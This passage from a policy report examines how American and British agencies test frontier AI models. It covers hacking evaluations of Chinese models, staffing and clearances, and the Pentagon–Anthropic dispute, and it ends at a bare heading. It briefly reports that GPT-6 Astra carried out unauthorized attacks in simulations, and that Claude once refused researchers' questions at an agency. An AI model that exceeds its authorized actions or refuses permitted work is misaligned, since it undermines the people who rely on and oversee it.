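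*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026), CAISI's report on a second Chinese model, is partly consistent with the British figure. CAISI found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. Overall, GLM-5.2 was closer to a model released six months before it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's safeguards and security to be mixed.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

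The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, planned to let anyone download it by July 27, so the report gave defenders a few days' warning.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

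The institutes also tested the models on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

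The institutes called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They did not explain the hosting problem, but they may not have wanted to send unpublished tasks to a server they didn't control, and nobody could yet download the model.

The DeepSeek and Kimi reports include no results on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Neither has a pass mark, so readers learn how the models rank but not whether officials consider any of them dangerous. Neither identifies a defense agency that helped, and the written findings on Kimi K3 don't name the American models used for comparison. These omissions are reasonable for tests that mostly use public tasks, but they mean readers learn almost nothing from the reports about what classified testing adds.

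CAISI also seems to have left out scores for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which were not secret. Its earlier evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included them, and NIST put that model's figure at about 26%. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the party, wrote to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, although the AI Action Plan required it to publish them where appropriate. Withholding such scores achieves very little, because anyone can put the same questions to a model they can download.

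The June halt on CAISI's publications was only partial, because both July reports still came out. Publication seems to have stopped after that. In late November, the newest item on the center's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the GLM-5.2 assessment.

UK AISI's list of publications includes no joint report on an American model since the two published in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute has continued alone, reporting in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A government can evidently publish a worrying result about a leading American model without releasing the test tasks.

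### What can cross borders

The UK and US AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint tests, shared research, shared access to models and transfers of expert staff. The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public, so it's unclear whether it covers classified material.

Sharing access to a model can partly make up for not sharing results. If Britain and the United States can both run the same unreleased model, each can test it against its own secrets without revealing its questions to the other. But the White House reportedly interrupted that access for 17 days in September 2026, during which Britain would have had to rely on whatever American testers chose to pass on.

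The United States and Britain have exchanged nuclear-weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so a British weapons scientist might be able to read what NNSA learned about Claude. A researcher at UK AISI would still need the right clearance and a reason to see it. No public document shows that NNSA has shared these findings with Britain.

Britain's agreement with Australia, a memorandum signed in Canberra on May 25, 2026, is more modest. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes will share what they learn about frontier models, research new risks and develop good testing practice together. They may also exchange staff. The announcement does not mention classified material or access to unreleased models. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Canada and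 New Zealand, so their spy agencies can exchange secret findings by other routes. It is unclear whether a finding about an AI model would reach the civilian institutes that way.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes countries outside the Five Eyes, such as Singapore, so its members can't expect to exchange secret threat information. Its published work is about methods. A country can use advice on how many attempts to run or how to report a score without knowing what another country asked its models. In December 2025 CAISI hosted members in San Diego, where they reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing, and they met again in Seoul in July 2026.

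Even advice about methods is not entirely neutral. In February 2026 NIST promised that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. But members can check this advice themselves, whereas they would have to trust the United States if it sent them only a warning that a certain model was dangerous.

### Stand-in tasks, summaries and cleared reviewers

A stand-in task is an unclassified exercise that requires roughly the same skills as a secret one. Testers could give a group of models both a secret test on bomb design and a public one on reactor physics. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, the public test could give outsiders, allies and developers without clearances a rough guide to performance on the secret one. DualChem partly does this for chemistry, although outsiders can't examine its questions.

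A general biology test becomes a misleading stand-in for a secret one when a developer removes only the dangerous knowledge from a model. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering hazardous material out of the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, though further training might undo it. A filtered model could do well on the general test and badly on the secret one, so the general test would exaggerate the danger. Testers would have to compare the two tests again for each new generation of models.

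Summaries have the best record so far. NNSA's list of indicators was in effect a summary of secret work, written for the people who could act on it. An agency can also check a developer's repair without explaining the original failure, by running the secret test again and reporting only whether the model now passes. Each round reveals a little about the test, so the agency would have to limit the number of rounds.

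Public summaries of classified tests are harder to trust, because the agency that writes them also decides what to leave out. Agencies could at least always include basic test details, such as the number of attempts. CAISI and UK AISI already publish much of this for Chinese models, and very little of it would help an attacker.

A cleared reviewer from outside the testing agency could check the rest. The reviewer would read the secret tasks, look for wrong answers and unfair scoring, and publish an unclassified opinion on whether the test was sound. JASON, a group of independent scientists with clearances, has done similar reviews of secret government work in nuclear weapons policy for decades and released summaries of some studies. No government appears to have announced such a review for a classified AI test. The proposal to have federally funded research centers run NSA's tests would bring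 in outside expertise, but the centers would report in secret.

If a qualified outside reviewer confirmed that the tasks are realistic and the scoring is correct, that would answer the main objection to secret tasks without revealing any of them. If the reviewer also reported each year whether officials had moved the pass mark, companies would have less reason to suspect favoritism. The review would not help a developer fix a model or give an ally access to a result.

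## Who has the staff, clearances and facilities

Few people have both the skill to get the best performance out of a frontier model and the clearance to read the classified reports that show which abilities are dangerous. Most people with the skill work for AI companies, and most people with the clearance work for security agencies, weapons laboratories or their contractors. Whichever body leads the testing has to bring the two groups together.

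### Money and staff at the two institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much the larger institute. In June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, up from about 30 technical researchers two years earlier. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the October 2026 Budget confirmed the promised £120 million and set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The new unit will need people with similar skills, so it may compete with AISI for staff.

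NIST does not appear to publish a headcount for CAISI. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. The Washington think tank IFP puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

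These budgets allow a rough estimate of CAISI's size. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support, and adds about 30% for overhead, contracts and computing. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The real number could be higher if many employees earn less or if other agencies pay for borrowed staff. But CAISI has six teams, so 22 to 33 people would mean only about four to six on each, including the teams that test for hacking and for chemical and biological risks.

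IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan would take at least $84 million. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Even $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes that a finished test can run for many years without major changes, but UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks were becoming too easy for the best models within months.

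CAISI has also stopped hiring, at least for now. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join through federal jobs, guest researcher posts and other routes. By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time."

### Changes of leadership at CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department thanked Burns and explained only that it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed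 after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The department's statement neither confirms nor contradicts that report.

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had worked at the Office of Naval Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He knew both the military and the department that oversees the weapons laboratories, so his background was close to what supporters of a convening institute would want. He resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on July 21 that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

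The center may also lose some of its senior staff to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISI officials there in October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both to co-manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

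The move could give the testers more influence, and some people who spoke to ABC News thought it might bring more money. But if CAISI has only a few dozen employees, three senior officials hold a large share of its experience. Those officials would presumably spend more time advising on policy and less supervising tests.

### Losses on the defense side

The Pentagon has far more money for AI than CAISI does. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems, according to MeriTalk, though most of that would go to drones, vehicles and software rather than to testers. CDAO, the Pentagon's main AI office, nonetheless lost many senior leaders and technical staff between January and August 2025.

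Radha Plumb, who ran the office under President Biden, left in January 2025. Douglas Matty took over that spring and then moved to the Golden Dome missile defense program. Cameron Stanley has run the office since January 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, he previously led Project Maven and worked at Amazon Web Services. The office does not appear to publish how many of its remaining staff test models.

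The independent test office shrank more abruptly. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous strength. He also ended its contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The staff cut left fewer people outside the military services who can question a test plan or notice that a result is too good. Testing continued because the services' own test organizations, which are much larger, run most operational tests. The office has 46 people to oversee the testing of ships, aircraft and missiles and can probably spare very few for language models, so advocates of separate military testing have to explain who would check it.

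### Secondments and joint appointments in Britain

Governments can also borrow expertise through secondments, or temporary loans of employees. Adam Beaumont is the best-documented example of a move between an intelligence agency and a civilian AI institute. His official biography, *Interim Director*, describes him as GCHQ's former chief AI officer, who led an AI research laboratory and managed crises during major terrorist incidents.

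Beaumont became UK AISI's interim director in the second half of 2025, replacing Oliver Ilott. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to a previous position at GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

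A GCHQ official led the institute for about a year and then returned to GCHQ. This worked like a secondment, though officials do not seem to have called it one. The institute gained a leader who already had an intelligence officer's knowledge of threats, and GCHQ got back an official who knew how civilian scientists test models. The institute's current directors have different backgrounds. Henry de Zoete is a technology entrepreneur, and Nate Burnikell, according to UKTN, has spent a decade in various government departments.

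Jade Leung holds a joint appointment at UK AISI and the prime minister's AI Taskforce, but nobody appears to hold a comparable joint post at UK AISI and Dstl.

Less senior moves are harder to trace. The UK's AI Security Institute says that some of its policy, operations and strategy staff come from "the national security community," and its job advertisements mention secondments as a way to join. It does not identify anyone seconded from GCHQ, Dstl or the armed forces. In 2024 the institute announced a partnership with Canada that would allow secondments between the two countries' institutes, but there is no public count of how many people have taken part.

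### Details between American agencies

American agencies call such a loan a detail. In a "non-reimbursable" detail, the employee's own agency keeps paying the salary, so the borrowing agency pays almost nothing. IFP recommends details from partner agencies as a stopgap for CAISI. It also suggests using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Under the Economy Act, other agencies could instead pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. IFP thinks none of this would sustain even a minimal CAISI.

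There appears to be no public record of a defense or intelligence agency detailing staff to CAISI. The TRAINS taskforce is public, and its members stay in their own jobs, so a nuclear weapons expert can help with a test without changing employers or giving up a secure office. But the expert's own managers still decide how much time the work gets, so CAISI may have to wait if a model arrives during a busy month at Los Alamos.

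The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a talent-exchange program that would quickly lend data scientists, software engineers and other AI specialists to agencies that needed them, with advice from the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy. It also called on agencies including CAISI, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence services to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

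There is little public sign that the exchange has helped model testing. IFP was still describing staff details to CAISI as something the administration could try in 2026, which suggests they were not yet common. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management launched US Tech Force, a program to hire about 1,000 technologists for terms of up to two years. But it recruits new people, most of them early in their careers, and does not move experienced weapons or intelligence specialists to where testers need them.

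The exchange might still start through the president's Super Intelligence Force. According to ExecutiveGov, the force's members include Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversees CDAO. Kupor and Michael could arrange for agencies to lend each other staff without a new law.

### Clearances and nationality

A newly hired researcher cannot begin classified work until investigators have checked their finances, travel, foreign contacts and background. In early 2025, a typical top secret investigation in the United States took about eight months, during which developers could release several new models. An agency can sometimes grant interim access, and borrowing a specialist who already has a clearance avoids most of the wait. Access to nuclear weapons data requires further approval from the Energy Department.

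CAISI employs only US citizens. This simplifies clearances but excludes many AI researchers in the United States, a large share of whom were born abroad.

Britain recruits from a wider pool. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* to manage its hacking tests, and encouraged people of any nationality to apply. The job required Security Check, a clearance that allows regular access to secret material but only occasional, supervised access to top secret material. The institute offered to sponsor applicants who did not have it.

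Applicants for the post should "normally" have lived in Britain for the past five years. A Canadian who has worked in London since 2020 would meet that condition, but a British citizen who spent those years at a company in San Francisco might not. The rule can make it harder for an institute to hire people with recent experience at leading developers, most of which are American. The word "normally" allows exceptions, but officials do not publish how often they make them.

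An institute can partly avoid the problem by having uncleared staff run the model while cleared staff supply the classified knowledge. For example, UK AISI's researchers could build a simulated network, and people from the National Cyber Security Centre could decide which attack it should imitate. This works less well when the tester has to react to the model's answers, because someone who doesn't know which details matter can't ask the right follow-up questions.

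### Pay and ties to AI companies

Governments pay much less than AI companies. Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty." The highest salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. IFP thinks CAISI would have to use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more.

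UK AISI offers salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, plus a pension contribution. The top salary combines a base of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. Without the allowance, many candidates probably would not apply. The institute also advertises early access to unreleased models, the chance to publish, and freedom from pressure to ship a product.

Hiring from AI companies creates conflicts of interest. An American official who owns shares in a developer generally may not work on matters that would affect the shares' value. Ethics rules also usually bar new officials for a year from working on specific matters involving a former employer, unless the agency authorizes the work.

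A researcher who leaves Anthropic for CAISI and keeps shares in the company would have a conflict of interest when testing Anthropic's next model. The same is true of testing OpenAI's, because a bad result for a competitor could make the shares more valuable. Selling the shares would solve this, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. If two members of a five-person team had such conflicts, the team might have to test certain models without them.

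If the Post's account of Burns's removal is right, candidates can also be ruled out for political reasons because of where they used to work, and selling their shares would not solve that. Only a few companies train frontier models, and nearly everyone with recent experience of training them has worked for one of those companies. Excluding Anthropic's former staff would leave CAISI with far fewer candidates, and researchers from other companies might wonder whether their company would be next.

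UK AISI has taken the opposite approach and hired people from AI companies. Leung led a team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires bring experience, but the institute also needs clear rules about who tests which company's model.

### Classified computers that can run the models

Testers who ask a model secret questions need a secure computer powerful enough to run it. Ordinary secure office machines can't run the largest models, which need many specialized chips just to fit in memory. The developer also has to let the government keep a copy of its most valuable secret, the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behavior.

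Long tests need more secure computing. UK AISI's simulated company network has a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion. At an illustrative speed of 10,000 tokens a second, a secure system would need about 28 hours for that one test of one model. Testers also have to try different prompts and tools and repeat failed runs, and the June 2026 order on cyber testing gives them no more than 30 days.

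The shortage has two known workarounds. One is to rent space on a cloud company's classified servers, as Anthropic did with Amazon when nuclear specialists tested Claude. The other is to put the model on a weapons laboratory's own computer. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. The installation was mainly for research, but it shows that a developer will hand over a model to a facility it trusts.

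CAISI's agreements with developers support classified testing, but NIST does not disclose which computers the center uses or how much time it gets on them. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which it could use for long unclassified tests. The institute lists no classified machines in its published account of those resources. The security agencies and weapons laboratories probably have much better facilities than both institutes, though they also have not published their testing capacity.

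### Which view the staffing favors

In Britain, staffing favors a civilian institute with a security mission. UK AISI has the largest publicly documented team of government model testers, which it attracted with pay, computing and some freedom to publish. GCHQ has, in effect, already lent it a leader. The case for the institute depends as much on money as on its mission. That case is weaker for tests that need top secret knowledge, because the public record does not show how many of the staff have access to it.

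The United States could not copy this on CAISI's present budget. For now, CAISI is better suited to coordinating tests than to running them alone, since a few dozen people cannot cover hacking, chemistry, biology and nuclear weapons. But coordination also takes staff to negotiate with developers, set up the models and get help from other agencies. CAISI has no permanent director and may lose some senior staff to the White House, so it may struggle to do even that.

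Security agencies have the advantage in clearances and secure computers. NSA may also have plenty of people who can test a frontier model, but it does not publish the number. There are some reasons for doubt about their partners. IFP notes that CISA, which shares responsibility for the new cyber benchmark, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

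Complete separation looks worst on staffing grounds. Duplicate programs would be wasteful even with enough staff, and the Pentagon's independent test office has only about half the people it had before the May 2025 cut.

More money could improve U.S. staffing fairly quickly. By IFP's assumptions, the $27 million in the president's request would support about 60 people, and $84 million about 185. New hires would still have to wait for clearances, so borrowing cleared staff would help sooner. If NSA and the weapons laboratories each lent CAISI two or three cleared testers for a year, the center could have several more people able to do classified work within weeks. If NSA already has a large and skilled testing staff, however, it would make more sense to send CAISI's model experts there.

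## Whether testers can judge models their own government buys

Even a tester with enough staff and secure computers may find it hard to be frank about a model that the rest of its government wants to use. Some American agencies buy frontier models for war and intelligence while others test the same models for danger, and the Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad. In 2026 the Pentagon also excluded a leading developer as a security risk after a dispute over contract terms.

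People who call a tester independent may have any of three things in mind:

- Who pays the tester: an office may soften its findings if the officials who set its budget want the product.
- Who can suppress a result: a finding does little good if someone with an interest in the product can keep it from Congress, the public or the people who would use the model.
- Who gains from a pass: a pass is a finding that lets a purchase or a release go ahead, and a tester who wants that outcome may not look very hard for faults.

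| Tester | Who pays | Who can suppress a result | Who gains from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Commerce and the White House | Commerce, which promotes American AI |
| NSA | Pentagon and intelligence budgets | NSA, its superiors and the White House | NSA itself, if it wants to use the model |
| CDAO | Pentagon | Pentagon leaders | CDAO, whose main job is getting AI into use |
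| Operational test office | Pentagon | Pentagon leaders, but the office also reports to Congress | The offices and services buying the system |
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, which took over the institute from the technology ministry in 2026 | Ministers | Departments that want to use the model |

None of these bodies appears to charge developers for its tests, so they avoid the usual complaint that private auditors are paid by the companies they audit. However, other agencies in their own government have interests that can push a result up or down. CAISI treats a high hacking score as a warning, but an agency that breaks into foreign networks may see the same score as a reason to buy the model.

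### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its adoption of advanced AI (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). All four companies now let CAISI test their models, so CAISI regularly evaluates its own government's suppliers. Together the contracts could be worth $800 million, 80 times CAISI's annual budget.

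By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them, although it had said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. On May 5, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No public information shows that either set of agreements depends on the other.

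### Speed and testing in the January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026), requires CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat meeting this deadline as a "primary procurement criterion" when choosing future models.

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and limits on data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. CDAO must track AI projects and rank them by speed and impact. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes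 a speech in which he called barriers in testing and other areas "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

The plan does include trials. Hegseth wants units to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and get quick updates, and he wants CDAO to measure how much people use each tool and how it affects their missions. Soldiers will notice some problems that engineers would miss. But a popular tool can still be wrong fairly often, and users may discover a fault only after relying on the answer. The strategy also covers much more than office chatbots. One of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

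The strategy mentions neither CAISI nor the Pentagon's operational test office. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the law that requires realistic testing of major weapons, but a chatbot on a shared platform would not normally count as a major weapons program.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, is more supportive of testing. It requires rigorous testing of the systems that security agencies adopt, and calls for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It also requires agencies to offer the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". Officials have not explained publicly how to do both within 30 days.

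### The terms Anthropic would not drop

Hegseth's strategy also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. AI companies usually have a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with the product. The new language would leave the law as the only limit on how the military uses these services.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account of what followed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal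 autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor switch off a model the Pentagon was running.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails about those two with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

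The Pentagon held that commanders answer to the president and the law, not to a supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but thinks a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on. That is a reasonable worry for a commander, but it is weaker when the supplier has written down the restriction in advance, since planners can assign the work to another tool.

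Testers could have helped with one part of this argument, whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Operational tests measure this kind of reliability, but no public account mentions either side proposing one. Testers could not have settled the argument about surveillance, which is about what a government should be allowed to do.

### The measures against the company

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude endangered the military and the second implied that the military needed it.

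Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove the company's products.

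Michael had written the justification, a four-page memorandum, on March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do this and no discussion of whether the Pentagon's own tests would catch such a change. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close here".

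### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, had not let it respond beforehand, and had used a law that did not fit the facts. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

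The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears cases under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 the court refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. They upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

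The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, so Hegseth needed only a reasonable concern that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act does require malice.

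The majority accepted rather thin evidence. It relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had considered a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had promptly worked on a fix. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning would apply to any developer that supplies a model to the Pentagon.

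On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief, arguing that no company can promise safe products if the Pentagon may punish any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

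The appeals court appears not to have decided on a rehearing by the start of December 2026, so the designation it upheld is still in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of a television interview, quotes Michael as saying on November 20 that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". It also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed.

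### Whether the dispute reached the testers

The Energy Department's work with Anthropic suffered most clearly. In early March NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, noted that NNSA had worked with Anthropic on the tool that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Public records do not show whether the orders covered that project. If they did, Anthropic could have kept running the tool, which it operates itself, but would have lost NNSA's help in updating it. Judge Lin's injunction blocked the measures three weeks later, but it is unclear whether the joint work resumed.

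The effect on CAISI seems to have been small. Offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, but testing a model is different from using it at work. CAISI's May announcement treated its earlier partnerships, including one with Anthropic, as renegotiated and still in force. CAISI also appears to have tested an Anthropic model shortly before Commerce imposed export controls on June 12, which it lifted on June 30. CAISI therefore kept its access while another department was excluding the company and its own was restricting the company's sales.

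NSA seems to have gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model during the dispute, although it belongs to the department that had declared the company a risk. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that NSA began deploying the model around April. Anthropic had briefed several agencies on Mythos before making it available outside the company. In May, according to Freedom Bunker, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" because it is good at finding and repairing software flaws. NSA also helps decide which models count as dangerous under the June executive order, so it both judges and uses the same kind of hacking ability.

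NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the break, could make later disputes like this harder on testers. It tells security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including that no company should be able to block the use of a system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason. That reason was evidently included because the government might need to test a model it refuses to buy. CAISI's voluntary agreements probably don't count as contracts under the memorandum, but a weapons laboratory's work with a developer could.

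Developers might also reasonably respond to the government's measures by telling officials less about their models' weaknesses. In January Amodei had sent Michael the kind of information testers most want from a developer, a detailed explanation of how Claude behaves and where it fails. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Nobody has shown that developers are telling officials less, and all the leading developers still had agreements with CAISI in May.

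### Whether a model had to pass a test before fielding

According to evidence that Anthropic gave the court and the government did not rebut, cloud providers and the Pentagon carry out security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The testers send the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic answers the testers' questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

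A defense evaluation was therefore a condition of fielding Claude. There is no public information about which Pentagon office ran it, what the pass mark was or whether any version failed. This requirement seems to conflict with Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products. Both could be true if the Pentagon checks security and general behavior but leaves the vendor to show that a product works on a particular mission.

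In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, also cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified data. That approval concerns how securely a cloud service handles information, so it does not show whether the model's answers are good.

No public document requires a CAISI evaluation before the Pentagon fields a model. The framework Congress ordered for the Pentagon would let officials reuse CAISI's results, but it isn't due until June 2027. For now, CAISI could find a serious weakness in a model and the Pentagon could field that model without knowing about it.

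Test results seem to have mattered very little in the decision to exclude Anthropic. The Pentagon had repeatedly evaluated Claude and its customers had praised it, but the memorandum in which officials then declared it a risk did not cite a failed test. An independent tester could have published evidence against that judgment but could not have stopped officials from making it.

### CAISI as helper and promoter

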